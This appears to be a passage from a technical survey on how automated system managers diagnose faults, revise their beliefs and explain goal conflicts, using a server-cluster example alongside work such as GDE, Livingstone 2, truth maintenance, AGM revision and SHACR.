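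Repairs provide further evidence. In a variant with an unprotected bulb, the program finds the bulb faulty and has it repaired, but the bulb still doesn't light. The program then infers that a surge damaged both the bulb and the relay.

In the cluster, a history of this kind might let the manager report that B's sensor has been misreading since a firmware update that morning. The operator could then check the other servers that received the update. This approach requires developers to list the events that can cause damage, whereas Reiter's method needs only a description of healthy behaviour. Balduccini and Gelfond also assume that the program's observations are correct. The cluster's knowledge base can satisfy this assumption because it stores the sensor's reading separately from the conclusion that B is too hot.

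### Machines whose parts disagree

Nobody can write a precise model of healthy behaviour for a vision system that has learned to recognise pedestrians, so Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* uses looser, common-sense rules, such as that a street light cannot cross the road. A monitor on each subsystem checks its output against these rules and sends a judgement, with reasons, to a central synthesiser. The synthesiser looks for contradictions between subsystems and chooses which to rely on. In a self-driving car, it puts the passengers' safety first, then their perceived safety, their comfort, and finally efficiency.

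Gilpin demonstrated the method on a simulation of the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. About six seconds before the impact, the vision system was switching between the labels "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object", while the lidar, which measures distances with light, had detected a large moving object. The vision monitor flagged its subsystem's output as unreasonable because the three labels have little in common, while the lidar monitor found nothing wrong. The synthesiser discounted the vision output and relied on the lidar. It recommended that the car veer and slow down, and gave a short explanation in English.

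Three repetitions of the simulation gave consistent results, but they covered only one scenario, with three subsystems and rules that Gilpin wrote by hand, so they show little about how often the method would find the right fault. In *Accountability Layers* (2023), Gilpin distinguishes the internal explanations that subsystems exchange to justify their behaviour from the system-wide account given to a person. The synthesiser in Gilpin's thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, produces a tree of arguments that people can query to see what supports a conclusion or what would have happened otherwise.

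The synthesiser gave the lidar's report priority partly because it concerned a threat to safety, which is a separate reason from how likely the lidar was to be right. In the cluster, a manager that prioritised protecting hardware might shut B down because of the 95 °C reading, even though a faulty sensor is the more likely explanation. The shutdown could be sensible, but an honest explanation would have to describe it as a precaution and not claim that B was found to be hot.

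Many anomaly detectors produce only a score for how unusual the data are, or a label such as "abnormal", without giving reasons. A detector that has learned how B's readings normally move together might flag 95 °C and 55 °C as inconsistent, even if nobody has modelled the fan. This helps where models are missing. But the score would be the same for a broken sensor as for a broken probe, so the operator would still have to work out which had failed. A classifier trained on past faults might output "sensor fault", and a language model might write a plausible root-cause analysis, but neither necessarily determines which other explanations the evidence rules out. Gilpin proposes treating an anomaly as behaviour for which the system has no adequate explanation, rather than as a statistical outlier.

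### A diagnoser in orbit

In 2004, engineers installed Livingstone 2, a model-based diagnosis program from NASA's Ames Research Center, on the satellite Earth Observing One. The program predicted how each command should change the state of the satellite's subsystems, compared the prediction with sensor readings, and used the differences to isolate faults, according to *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*.

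The satellite already had monitors that each compared one measurement, such as battery charge, with a limit. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* (Hayden, Sweet and Shulman) describes these monitors as simple to write and inspect, and easy to switch off one at a time. However, a single power failure could set off many of them without indicating the common cause. They also could not detect a failed sensor, or show that either a component or its sensor might be at fault, which is the difficulty with server B.

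The team defined 17 scenarios with simulated faults in the imaging instruments and the data recorder, and validated 16 of them in flight. In one type of failure, an instrument's cover did not move on command because its power supply had failed. Livingstone 2 diagnosed a fault in the power supply and not in the cover, since a working cover would not move without power either. For some faults it reported more than one candidate diagnosis, and it could revise their ranking when new readings arrived.

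The program then ran for at least 143 days in total, while the satellite made about 15 observations a day. No real fault occurred in the parts it covered, so the experiment demonstrates stable operation and correct diagnosis of simulated faults, but not of real ones. The program raised two false alarms, both because its record of commands was incomplete or late. In one, it received data on the recorder's activity during a transmission to Earth but not the commands that had started that activity. In the other, an overloaded processor delayed notice of the command to switch on a motor's power, so the program received it about 0.3 seconds after the data showing that the motor had power. An explanation based on either diagnosis would have followed correctly from the program's data but identified a healthy part as faulty.

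Maintaining the model was also a problem. When the satellite took on new activities, the team wanted to extend the model but lacked the resources, so it made only minimal changes. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, Kurien and R-Moreno (2010) drew on several testbeds and flight experiments to examine why model-based diagnosis had not brought spacecraft operations the benefits they had expected.

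### Missing models, combined faults and computing cost

Because the 1987 method needs no models of how components fail, it can catch failures that nobody foresaw. It also accepts any misbehaviour from a faulty part, however strange. De Kleer and Williams compare GDE with an earlier program, SOPHIE, which had a list meant to cover every way each component could fail. SOPHIE could clear a component that showed none of these failures, which GDE cannot do, but this was reliable only if the list was complete. Later diagnosers combined models of known failures with an "unknown" category for the rest, which gave them more possibilities to search.

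A gap in the model of healthy behaviour is more serious. If the air conditioning in the server room failed and the model did not include it, B could become hot with its sensor, fan and meter all working. The diagnoser would still conclude that one of the three was faulty.

Several simultaneous faults can mislead a diagnoser even if its model is perfect. In one of de Kleer and Williams's examples, the middle multiplier and the second adder are both faulty, and their errors cancel out at the second output. After three measurements, GDE put the probability of a fault in the first adder at 94 per cent, although that adder was healthy. After two more, it gave 97 per cent to the pair that was actually faulty. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when a diagnosis reaches a threshold such as 90 per cent, or a higher one if mistakes would be serious. With a 90 per cent threshold, GDE would have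 stopped at the wrong diagnosis. The cluster's 98 per cent probability of a sensor fault is likewise a good reason to test the sensor, but it doesn't prove that the sensor is broken.

Faults with a common cause are a further problem, because GDE assumes that components fail independently. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance that a surge had damaged both B's fan and its probe, the probability of {fan, probe} would rise from 1 to nearly 6 per cent and the sensor's would fall to 93. De Kleer and Williams note that their method could handle dependent faults, but would need a great deal of data on how failures occur together.

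Neither GDE nor Balduccini and Gelfond's program can represent intermittent faults. GDE assumes that a measured value does not change. A loose cable might make B's sensor read 95 °C for one second and the correct temperature afterwards. Balduccini and Gelfond's program would test the sensor, find it healthy and drop the correct diagnosis. If the other suspects also passed their tests, the program would report that it found no diagnosis, and the designers would look for an error in the model. Balduccini and Gelfond suggest that adding actions with uncertain outcomes might solve the problem, but leave that to future work.

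The number of possible sets of faulty components doubles with each additional component, from 16 for the four parts of server B to over a million for 20 parts. Reiter points out that no procedure can always decide whether a set of statements in full first-order logic is consistent, although this is possible for many practical systems, such as digital circuits. Each consistency check can take a lot of computation, so Reiter's algorithm reuses earlier results. For an example circuit with five parts, it needed five checks and computed only two of the 12 conflict sets.

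de Kleer and Williams found that GDE's effort tended to grow with the square or cube of the number of potential faults, since one to three faults usually explain the symptoms, but it can still grow exponentially in the worst case. They therefore search for the most probable diagnoses first and ignore those below a threshold. Reiter's algorithm can stop after single or double faults. Such limits also reduce what an explanation can contain. If the cluster's manager had considered only single faults, it would still have named the sensor, but it could not have told the operator that a failed fan and a failed probe would fit the readings too.

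## Revising beliefs when observations disagree

The second probe's reading of 55 °C makes the cluster's knowledge base inconsistent, because the knowledge base also contains the conclusion that B is overheating and the assumption that both thermometers work. According to the diagnosis, the sensor is the most likely cause, but the manager still has to update its knowledge base. Belief revision means changing a knowledge base to include new information without contradiction.

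Logic can show that beliefs contradict each other, but not which one to give up. Gärdenfors gives an example in *Belief Revision* of a database with four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one statement must be false, and giving up any of the four would restore consistency. Someone who gives up the first must also decide how much of it to keep. Both "all European swans except this one are white" and "all European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white" would be consistent with the black bird.

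Two lines of research deal with this choice. Truth maintenance, which began in artificial intelligence, stores the reasons for each belief, so that withdrawing an assumption also withdraws the beliefs that rested on it. The AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), sets conditions that any rational revision should meet and ranks beliefs by how reluctantly a reasoner should give them up. In *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, Shapiro (1998) was amazed that the two groups of researchers almost never cited each other.

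### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle built an early truth maintenance system in 1979. It worked alongside a reasoning program and recorded that program's inferences. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) writes each reason as a triple (I, O, c). The conclusion c holds if the system believes everything in the list I and nothing in the list O. Statements that the system believes are "in" and the rest are "out". A statement that is out need not be false, since the system may have no reason to believe it.

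The list O makes assumptions possible. The cluster's manager can believe that B's sensor is healthy for as long as it has no reason to believe the opposite. With ∅ for an empty list, its reasoning about the shutdown looks like this:

1. (∅, {sensor faulty}, sensor healthy)
2. ({sensor reads 95 °C, sensor healthy}, ∅, B is overheating)
3. ({B is overheating, stop rule}, ∅, B must stay off)

The system does not understand any of these statements, so the reasoning program has to report that the two thermometers contradict each other. A procedure called dependency-directed backtracking then follows the reasons back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it, which are that the sensor is healthy and that the probe is healthy. It chooses one of them and defeats it by adding a new reason. If the manager follows the diagnosis and blames the sensor, the new reason is:

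4. ({probe healthy, sensor reads 95 °C, probe reads 55 °C}, ∅, sensor faulty)

"Sensor faulty" is now in, so the first reason no longer applies and the change passes down the chain.

| Statement | What it rests on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's sensor reads 95 °C | Observation | In | In |
| B's sensor is healthy | No reason to think it faulty | In | Out |
| B is overheating | The reading and the healthy sensor | In | Out |
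| B must stay off | The overheating and the stop rule | In | Out |
| The manager switched B off | Record of the command | In | In |
| Latency is 340 ms because A carries the whole load | Measurement, and B being off | In | In |

The manager keeps the reading because the sensor did report 95 °C. It would also have kept "B is overheating" if that belief had a second, independent reason, such as a smoke alarm in B's rack. For the sake of the explanation, the table separates "B must stay off", a judgement about the present that no longer holds once its reason is withdrawn, from "the manager switched B off", a fact about the past. A manager that stored both as one entry would either keep B off without a reason or delete the record of having switched it off.

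Suppose the manager had already told the operator that B was off because it had overheated. It could build a correction from the same records:

"B probably did not overheat, contrary to the earlier report. The manager switched B off because B's sensor read 95 °C and it assumed the sensor was healthy. A second probe read 55 °C at the same moment, so the sensor is probably faulty (98%). Latency is 340 ms because A still carries the whole load. Temperature is no longer a reason to keep B off."

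The percentage comes from the diagnosis, and everything else here is in the table or the fourth reason. The correction is also faithful to the original decision, because it reports the assumption the manager acted on rather than its current belief.

Doyle's system works with one set of beliefs at a time. The system in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) instead labels each statement with the assumptions it depends on, as GDE does. When the two temperatures conflict, it records "sensor healthy" and "probe healthy" as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot both be true, and keeps both temperatures. The manager can then work out what follows from each temperature without retracting the other. This suits fault-finding, where several incompatible possibilities stay open at once.

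Tracking dependencies also saves work. In a small puzzle from de Kleer, trying every combination of three two-valued variables takes 24 demanding computations. A search that backs up one step after each failure takes 14, but eight of those are avoidable, mostly because they repeat earlier results or revisit a choice unrelated to the failure.

De Kleer's labels are incomplete as explanations, though. Shapiro points out that they lead straight to the underlying assumptions but don't record the steps in between. The label on "B must stay off" would list the assumption that the sensor is healthy but not the overheating. Chains of reasons like Doyle's are slower to follow, but Shapiro considers them excellent material for explanations.

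### The AGM conditions

The AGM theory represents a program's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains every logical consequence of its members, and leaves aside how the program stores them. Expansion, written K + φ, adds a statement φ and whatever follows from it, even if the result is inconsistent. Contraction, K − φ, removes φ and adds nothing. Revision, K ∗ φ, adds φ and gives up enough of the old beliefs to keep the result consistent. The table groups Gärdenfors's eight conditions on revision into six. The symbol ⊢ means that the statement after it is true by logic alone, and ¬φ means "not φ".

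| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| K ∗ φ is a belief set | The result contains all its own consequences |
| φ ∈ K ∗ φ | The result contains the new information |
| K ∗ φ ⊆ K + φ, with equality if ¬φ ∉ K | Revision adds nothing beyond φ and what follows from it, and gives up nothing if φ fits the old beliefs |
| K ∗ φ is inconsistent only if ⊢ ¬φ | The result is consistent unless φ is impossible in itself |
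| If ⊢ φ ↔ ψ, then K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ | The wording of the new information makes no difference |
| K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K ∗ φ) + ψ, with equality if ¬ψ ∉ K ∗ φ | Revising by φ and ψ together is the same as revising by φ and then adding ψ, if ψ fits the result |

The second condition is another reason to store a sensor's reading separately from the temperature itself. Revision always accepts its input, so a manager that received "B is at 95 °C" would have to believe it and give up some other belief.

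A revision can always proceed in two steps, first removing whatever contradicts the new information and then adding it:

K ∗ φ = (K − ¬φ) + φ

The hard part is choosing which old beliefs to remove. The manager should lose as little information as possible, but applying that principle literally causes problems. Suppose the manager has to accept a statement that contradicts its beliefs, and always keeps one of the largest subsets of its old beliefs that are consistent with the new statement. Gärdenfors reports a proof that it would end up with a definite opinion on every statement it can express, even where it has no evidence. The cautious alternative is to keep only the beliefs that all of those subsets share. The manager would then believe only the new statement and its consequences, so news about B's sensor would erase what it knew about server A.

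AGM avoids both extremes with a ranking called epistemic entrenchment. If ψ is more entrenched than φ, written φ < ψ, the reasoner gives up φ first. The ranking has to respect logic. For instance, if φ implies ψ, then ψ must rank at least as high, because the reasoner can't drop ψ and keep φ. Gärdenfors cites a simple test by Rott for use in revisions, in which a reasoner removing φ keeps a belief ψ exactly if φ < ψ.

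In the cluster, the manager has to remove the belief "B is overheating" before it can accept that B is cool. Three beliefs jointly imply that B is overheating: the sensor's reading, the safe limit and the assumption that the sensor is healthy. Suppose the assumption ranks lowest of the three. If nothing else supports "B is overheating", that belief ranks no higher than the assumption. The manager then drops the assumption and keeps the reading and the limit, because they rank above "B is overheating".

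### Foundations or coherence

The truth maintenance and AGM traditions differ on what makes a belief reasonable. Truth maintenance follows the foundations view, on which a belief needs a reason and should be dropped when no reason for it remains, while AGM follows the coherence view, on which a belief may stay as long as it fits the others, regardless of where it came from.

The difference affects which conclusions remain after a revision. *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision* (Nebel, 1989) gives the example of a system that believes a device is working and that a working device outputs 5 volts, so it infers an output of 5 volts. The system then learns that the device is defective. The inferred voltage doesn't contradict this, so a method that keeps as many beliefs as possible is likely to retain the voltage belief. "B must stay off" could survive in the same way. The operator would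 then have a manager that no longer believed B had overheated but still wouldn't start it.

Doyle reports Gärdenfors's defence that the ranking can serve in place of reasons. Let r be "it is raining" and h "Oscar wears his hat". If the reasoner gives up r, whether it keeps h depends on how "r or not h" ranks against "r or h". When rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat, the first ranks higher and the reasoner gives up h too. The ranking contains the information that rain was the reason, but in a form that few operators could read. The method also fails when a belief has several independent reasons. Gärdenfors discusses a definition on which one belief is a reason for another if removing the first always removes the second. If a smoke alarm and a temperature reading each justified a shutdown independently, removing either would leave the shutdown justified, so neither would count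 as a reason for it.

Gärdenfors also argued that tracking where beliefs come from takes far more effort than it is worth, since people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not analyzed the effort required, and did so himself. When no reason depends on the absence of a belief, the time needed for updating grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. When some reasons do, such as those for the cluster's assumption about its sensor, the time can grow exponentially. The time for revision by a fixed ranking can also grow exponentially, and updating the ranking after each new inference would add to it. Gärdenfors may well be right that withdrawals are rare for everyday beliefs, but his argument is less persuasive for a manager whose sensors fail and whose operator wants to know why it acted.

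Nebel narrowed the gap between the two sides. When a contraction is applied to a base, the finite list of statements that somebody put into the system, it discards derived beliefs along with their support. In the voltage example, removing "the device is working" from the base leaves only the general rule, from which no voltage follows. This requires no separate machinery to track reasons. Doyle described backtracking as roughly giving up the least entrenched assumptions.

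For a system that has to explain itself, stored reasons are more useful than a ranking of beliefs because they supply the content of a correction. Doyle notes that beliefs which all support one another do little to explain why anyone holds them. But the system still needs some kind of ranking to decide whether to blame the sensor or the probe, and in the cluster the probabilities from the diagnosis provide one.

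### Agents that explain surprises to themselves

The manager in these examples revises its beliefs and then reports to a person. In research on goal-driven autonomy, an agent explains a surprise for its own use before deciding what to do next. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the framework and an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events).

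*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle in which a planner produces a series of actions and a set of expectations about what the world will look like as the agent carries them out. A controller compares these expectations with what the agent observes. If it finds a mismatch, called a discrepancy, it looks for a hidden condition that would explain it. This is abduction, or reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. The agent can then form a new goal that takes the hidden condition into account and weigh it against its existing goals, whereas ordinary replanning would look only for another way to reach the old goal.

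If B's sensor still read 95 °C an hour after the shutdown, the cluster's manager could use the same cycle. The manager would have expected B to cool down without power. A stuck sensor would explain the discrepancy, and the manager could adopt the goal of checking B's temperature another way before looking for ways to run the cluster on A alone.

The researchers tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a US Navy training simulation that includes opponents and hides much of the situation. They report that ARTUE performed well and that each component, including the explanation generator, contributed.

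Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012), in *DISCOVERHISTORY*, worked out the search for hidden causes in more detail. Their motivating example was the Mars rover Opportunity, which moved less than its human controllers expected while crossing a dune in May 2005. The controllers could not see the ground properly, but they inferred that the rover was stuck in loose soil and planned its escape accordingly. DiscoverHistory automates this kind of inference. Like Balduccini and Gelfond's program, it looks for unobserved events that would make its history consistent, where an event is something that happens automatically as soon as its conditions are met. It can also remove an event that it had only predicted, or suppose that some hidden fact was different from the start.

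In their worked example, a rover at location L0 receives a command to drive to L1. The program predicts an event that moves it there, but the next observation shows the rover still at L0. A second, unseen move could have taken the rover away from L1. But the rover must be trying to move for that to happen, and it stopped trying once it reached L1, so this repair creates a new inconsistency. Alternatively, the predicted move never happened because one of its conditions was false. The rover was certainly at L0, but the move also required that there be no pit at L0, and the rover cannot detect pits. Assuming there was a pit all along makes the history consistent. The program prefers the explanations that need the fewest changes to the original history.

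The experiments compared an agent with and without DiscoverHistory on modified versions of two standard planning problems, one with rovers and one with satellites. The agent achieved its goals more often with DiscoverHistory, and the difference was statistically significant. This is evidence that explaining a surprise improves an agent's next plan. The experiments did not compare DiscoverHistory with other explanation programs, because none could handle problems with this kind of event. They also did not test whether a person would understand the explanations, although an operator could use a statement like "the rover is probably in a pit".

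### Robots that repair their beliefs

A robot can also be wrong about its own situation. *Belief Repair for Intelligent Autonomous Robots*, an Austrian research project from 2010 to 2014, used the example of a robot that believes it is in a different office from the one it is actually in. Every plan based on this belief will fail, however carefully the robot plans. The project proposed giving the robot a background model of how it and its surroundings should behave. Model-based diagnosis would then find wrong or uncertain facts in the robot's knowledge base, instead of faulty hardware such as fans and sensors.

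The proposal goes further than the methods above by having the robot act to improve its beliefs. People do this when they walk back to the lift to check which floor they are on. The robot would likewise generate a plan to confirm a doubtful fact or delete it. In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz apply a related idea to faults. Their robot generates hypotheses about what has gone wrong and tests them by examining itself and acting in the world.

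The cluster's manager could test its diagnosis by starting B with no load and watching both thermometers. If the probe stayed near 55 °C and a technician's handheld thermometer agreed, the sensor would be the faulty part. The test carries some risk because B would heat up again in the unlikely case that both the fan and the probe have failed. An operator may want to approve the test first, so the manager has to present its diagnosis as a hypothesis.

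### A changed world or a wrong sensor

Two readings that disagree do not always call for a revision. Shapiro lists several reasons why a knowledge base may need to change, including contradictory sources and changes in the world since someone made an entry. The 95 °C and 55 °C readings came from the same moment, so they cannot both be right. If the probe's reading had come half an hour after the shutdown, both could have been accurate, since B would have cooled. A manager that had stored "B is at 95 °C" without a time would then find a contradiction where there was none. It might diagnose a healthy sensor as faulty and send the operator a false correction.

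Attaching times to observations removes the false contradiction, and a history like those DiscoverHistory builds can explain the change by an event, here the shutdown and the cooling that followed. But that program, like Balduccini and Gelfond's, treats every observation as true. If its designers modelled B's temperature as directly observed, the program could explain a false reading only by inventing a physical event. Sado and colleagues list flawed knowledge of how the world works, mistaken perception and hidden factors as possible causes of a discrepancy. Mistaken perception is the one that a model's designers can most easily rule out by accident.

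### When a revision saves the wrong belief

A revision can restore consistency and still keep the false belief. Doyle's backtracking procedure retracts only assumptions, never premises, which the designer entered as given. If the cluster's designers had stored the main sensor's accuracy as a premise and the probe's as an assumption, the procedure would retract the assumption that the probe was accurate, regardless of the fault rates. If both were premises, it would leave the contradiction unresolved.

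Minimal change can also mislead. Shapiro suggests applying it by withdrawing the assumption whose removal takes the fewest other beliefs with it, though he knew of no working system that did so. Suppose the manager had only the two thermometers to go by. Withdrawing trust in the sensor would remove the beliefs that there is overheating and that B must stay off, while withdrawing trust in the probe would remove only the belief that the temperature is 55 °C. The manager would therefore keep trusting the sensor because it has already based more beliefs on it. This makes a false belief harder to withdraw the more the manager acts on it.

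Other guidelines conflict with one another. Doyle mentions preferring beliefs that are more specific, more recent, longer established, more probable or from a higher authority. In the cluster, going by authority might mean trusting the main sensor, while going by probability might mean trusting the probe. Doyle also cites work with Wellman showing that combining such guidelines rationally faces the same obstacle as combining voters' preferences, for which no fully satisfactory method exists. So a correction should tell the operator why the manager blamed one part and not the other. The reason should be one the operator can check against experience, such as that the sensor fails more often than the fan and the probe fail together, rather than that the revision lost the fewest beliefs.

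Some systems leave the choice to a person. SNeBR, a belief revision system that Shapiro describes, shows the user all the possible culprits and lets them pick one. For wikis in which many people enter facts, Bry and Kotowski (2008), in *Reason Maintenance*, also expect users to make the final decision in many cases. They want the system to keep working sensibly in the meantime and to show where each inconsistency comes from. That is reasonable when someone has time to look, but a manager that must decide within seconds whether to cut power to a server has to choose first and report afterwards.

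### Operators who still act on the old account

An operator may go on holding a belief after the system has withdrawn it from the knowledge base. Doyle summarises experiments in which people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs, and often kept a belief after its original evidence had been completely discredited. The philosopher Gilbert Harman concluded from this that people do not keep track of what their beliefs rest on, and so cannot tell when new evidence undermines them. An operator who has read that B overheated may have ordered a new fan, moved work away from B's rack and warned a colleague about the cooling. If the system then reports only that the sensor is faulty, the operator has to work out that all three steps were based on the false report.

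The manager can help only with consequences it has recorded. Bry and Kotowski describe a wiki that puts a document on John's to-do list because someone has made him its reviewer. If a user removes John as reviewer, the wiki also removes the item. A manager could treat its own messages and repair tickets the same way, by recording that the ticket "replace B's fan" depends on the belief "B is overheating". If it later retracts that belief, it can find the ticket, cancel it and name it in the correction. It could not do this for the warning to the colleague, because it has no record of that warning.

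The operator may also discover a sensor fault before the manager detects it. Suppose the operator has checked B by hand and switches it back on while the manager still relies on the sensor. The sensor reads 95 °C, so the manager applies the stop rule and shuts B down again. Bry and Kotowski describe the same problem in their wiki, where a user deletes a label that the system has derived and the system immediately derives it again. They suggest letting the user's deletion stand as an exception to the rule. In the cluster, an exception to the stop rule would be dangerous if it remained after the faulty sensor was replaced, because B would have no protection against overheating. It would be safer for the manager to record the operator's check as evidence that the sensor is faulty. The manager could then use the probe's readings for B until someone replaced the sensor.

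## Explaining conflicts between goals

After a technician replaces B's sensor, the cluster's manager can rely on the sensor's readings again. The load, which had fallen, then rises, and no setting of the two servers keeps both latency within 200 ms and power within 900 W. This is a goal conflict, meaning that no available action satisfies all the goals at once. The manager has to miss one goal, and there is no fault to report as the cause. The operator needs to know which goal the manager gave up, why it chose that one, and whether the owners would have made the same choice.

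### How goals come into conflict

Early research on such conflicts dealt with networks and large computer systems, where administrators write policies for programs to follow. Moffett and Sloman (1994), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, distinguish policies that require or deter an action from policies that permit or forbid it. Two policies contradict each other when they give opposite instructions about the same action by the same subject on the same target, as when one permits the accounts supervisor to sign cheques and another forbids it. Moffett and Sloman consider this very serious, because neither policy indicates which should prevail and an automated system could stall. If one policy requires an action and another forbids it, the outcome is at least clear, since the system blocks the action. In the cluster, "stop any overheated server" would contradict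 "never stop B".

Goals can also compete for a resource without contradicting each other. Kephart describes a database that must answer a given number of queries per minute and also complete a full backup every 24 hours. One part of its manager calculates that the queries need 25 per cent more bandwidth and 10 per cent more memory. Another determines that the backup must start at once and run at high priority. The manager can't determine whether these plans are compatible until it has expressed both in the same terms, and the two parts may have made their plans at different times.

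Other goals are compatible except in certain conditions. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, studied inconsistencies that arise when engineers collect goals from several stakeholders. A standard example, which Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) use in *ACoRe*, is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but can ignite methane:

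G₁: □(m → ○¬p)

G₂: □(h → ○p)

Here m means that there is methane, h that the water is high, and p that the pump is on. The symbol □ means "always" and ○ "at the next moment". The pump can satisfy both goals until high water and methane occur together. This combination, h ∧ m, is the core of a boundary condition, a description of circumstances in which the goals cannot all hold. Dropping any one goal must make the remaining goals consistent with the condition. The condition also must not simply be the negation of the goals, because it would then mean only that the goals conflict whenever the system fails to meet them all.

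Faster responses take more electricity, so the cluster's two goals compete for a resource, but they conflict only under heavy load. The system should mention the load when it explains the conflict. Otherwise the operator might conclude that the owners had set impossible goals.

### Detection before and after deployment

A program can find contradictory rules before deployment by comparing their subjects, targets and actions, without knowing what the actions mean. Finding resource conflicts and conditional conflicts requires knowledge of the system. Charalambides, Flegkas and colleagues (2009), in *Policy conflict analysis for diffserv quality of service management*, had experts put this knowledge into detection rules for networks that treat some classes of traffic better than others. One rule is that a higher-priority class must not have a lower quality level than a lower-priority class.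 If one policy gives the top class a level of 0.8 and another gives a lower class 0.9, the check reports the two policies, classes and values. Detecting the conflict also produces the explanation, which consists of the rule's conditions with the actual values filled in.

Some conflicts appear only while the network is running. Suppose one policy caps a stream of traffic at 100 megabits per second and another raises its current rate by 20 per cent when demand grows. At 80 megabits the increase stays under the cap, but at 90 it would take the rate to 108. The analyser therefore checks the relevant rule each time an action occurs that could break a limit. Charalambides and colleagues demonstrated this run-time check on an emulated network. The check before deployment compares policies in pairs, so its running time grows with the square of their number, and checking 2,500 policies of one type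 took 39 seconds.

Detection rules find only the kinds of conflict that an expert has thought of. When goals are written in temporal logic, as they are for the mine pump, programs can derive boundary conditions from the formulas, but someone still has to model the pump and the water correctly.

Too many warnings are also a problem. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, point out that policies often overlap without harm, and use precedence between policies to decide which potential conflicts a user needs to see. This saves the user work, but a manager that hides a conflict should still record it, because an operator may later ask why one of the two policies had no effect.

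### Smart-home rules that never mention each other

Residents of smart homes usually write their rules one at a time. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives an example with three rules. The first starts a robot vacuum every day, the second registers a person as present when the hallway sensor detects movement, and the third unlocks the front door in the daytime when someone is present. If the vacuum passes the sensor in the daytime while the flat is empty, the door unlocks. Comparing the text of the rules would not reveal this problem, because the link between the vacuum and the sensor is physical.

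SHACR stores rooms, devices and rules in a graph, with a connection for each physical effect, such as a vacuum setting off a motion sensor. It covers direct contradictions, conflicts through a shared quantity, and conflicts through a longer chain of devices. For example, a heater and a motorised window can conflict through temperature if the heater warms the room until the window opens, which cools the room and starts the heater again.

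In SHACR's final design, the database only retrieves the part of the graph for one apartment, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decides which rules conflict. The paper nevertheless describes detection as deterministic traversal of the graph. An earlier version detected conflicts in the database query, but it could find only direct contradictions. For each conflict, SHACR collects the triggers, actions and descriptions of the two rules, and the model uses them to write an explanation and propose a repair for the resident to approve.

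Marghalani and colleagues tested SHACR in 70 simulated apartments with 203 rules, 88 of which were involved in conflicts. They scored it by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the conflicts and raises few false alarms.

| What the model received | F1 | Missed rules | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rules only | 0.59 | 46 | 14 |
| Graph | 0.79 | 18 | 20 |
| Graph and seven worked examples | 0.95 | 9 | 0 |

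The first two rows are good evidence that the graph helps, because both used the same model. The third row is less reliable as a forecast, because four of the examples targeted the patterns behind the earlier false alarms in the same apartments. Marghalani and colleagues accept that its perfect precision is probably optimistic. Without examples, SHACR found only 16 of the 31 conflicts that arose through a shared quantity.

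The explanations were not tested on residents. An account of the vacuum, the sensor and the door is more useful than a bare warning because a resident can compare it with the hallway. But after a repair, SHACR checks only for contradictory commands to a shared device, so it could report the vacuum problem as solved while the door still unlocks.

### Priority, utility or referral

A manager can settle a conflict with a fixed order of priority. *Precedence*, a slide from Imperial College London, lists two common orders: prohibitions override permissions, or specific policies override general ones. The first allows no exceptions to a prohibition. If the cluster's owners ranked power above latency, the manager would rule out running both servers at full speed, which takes 950 W. It would then pick the faster of the remaining settings, which is to throttle both servers (slow them down to save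 power).

The explanation is short enough for an operator to check at a glance: "Power ranks above latency, and throttling is the fastest setting within 900 W." However, a fixed order ignores how far each goal is missed, so this manager would accept a latency of two seconds to avoid exceeding the power limit by one watt. It also can't report whether the decision was close, because it never weighed one goal against the other.

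Charalambides and colleagues found that ranking policies does not settle every conflict in their networks, so they have administrators write a separate resolution rule for each kind of run-time conflict. For example, when a 20 per cent increase would take a rate of 90 megabits over a cap of 100, the rule sets the rate to exactly 100, whereas blocking the increase would leave it at 90. The management system can then cite the rule and the cap as its reasons, but it cannot explain why the administrator chose that rule.

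A utility function assigns a number to every state of the system, and the manager chooses the state with the highest number. Kephart contrasts this with an ordinary goal, which only divides states into desirable and undesirable, and so can't guide the manager when every reachable state is undesirable. A goal model like the one for the robot vacuum can show that throttling saves power but worsens latency, and a utility function adds how much each effect matters. The system then has more to explain than it would with a priority: the score of each option, the weights behind the scores and the margin between the chosen option and the others.

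The third possibility is to refer the conflict to a person. Charalambides and colleagues do this with conflicts they find before deployment. For the quality levels 0.8 and 0.9, an administrator could raise one or lower the other, and the right amount depends on the service the network is meant to provide.

The mine pump shows why logic alone can't make such a choice. One repair restricts the second goal, so that the pump runs only when the water is high and there is no methane. The other restricts the first goal, so that methane stops the pump only when the water is not high. The first repair risks a flood and the second an explosion. ACoRe, which searches automatically for repairs that remove a conflict while changing the original goals as little as possible, can generate both. Each adds one condition to one goal, so the amount of changed text gives no reason to prefer either, and a person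 has to decide which danger is worse. Across 25 sets of requirements, ACoRe's genetic search methods came close to three of the eight repairs that people had written by hand.

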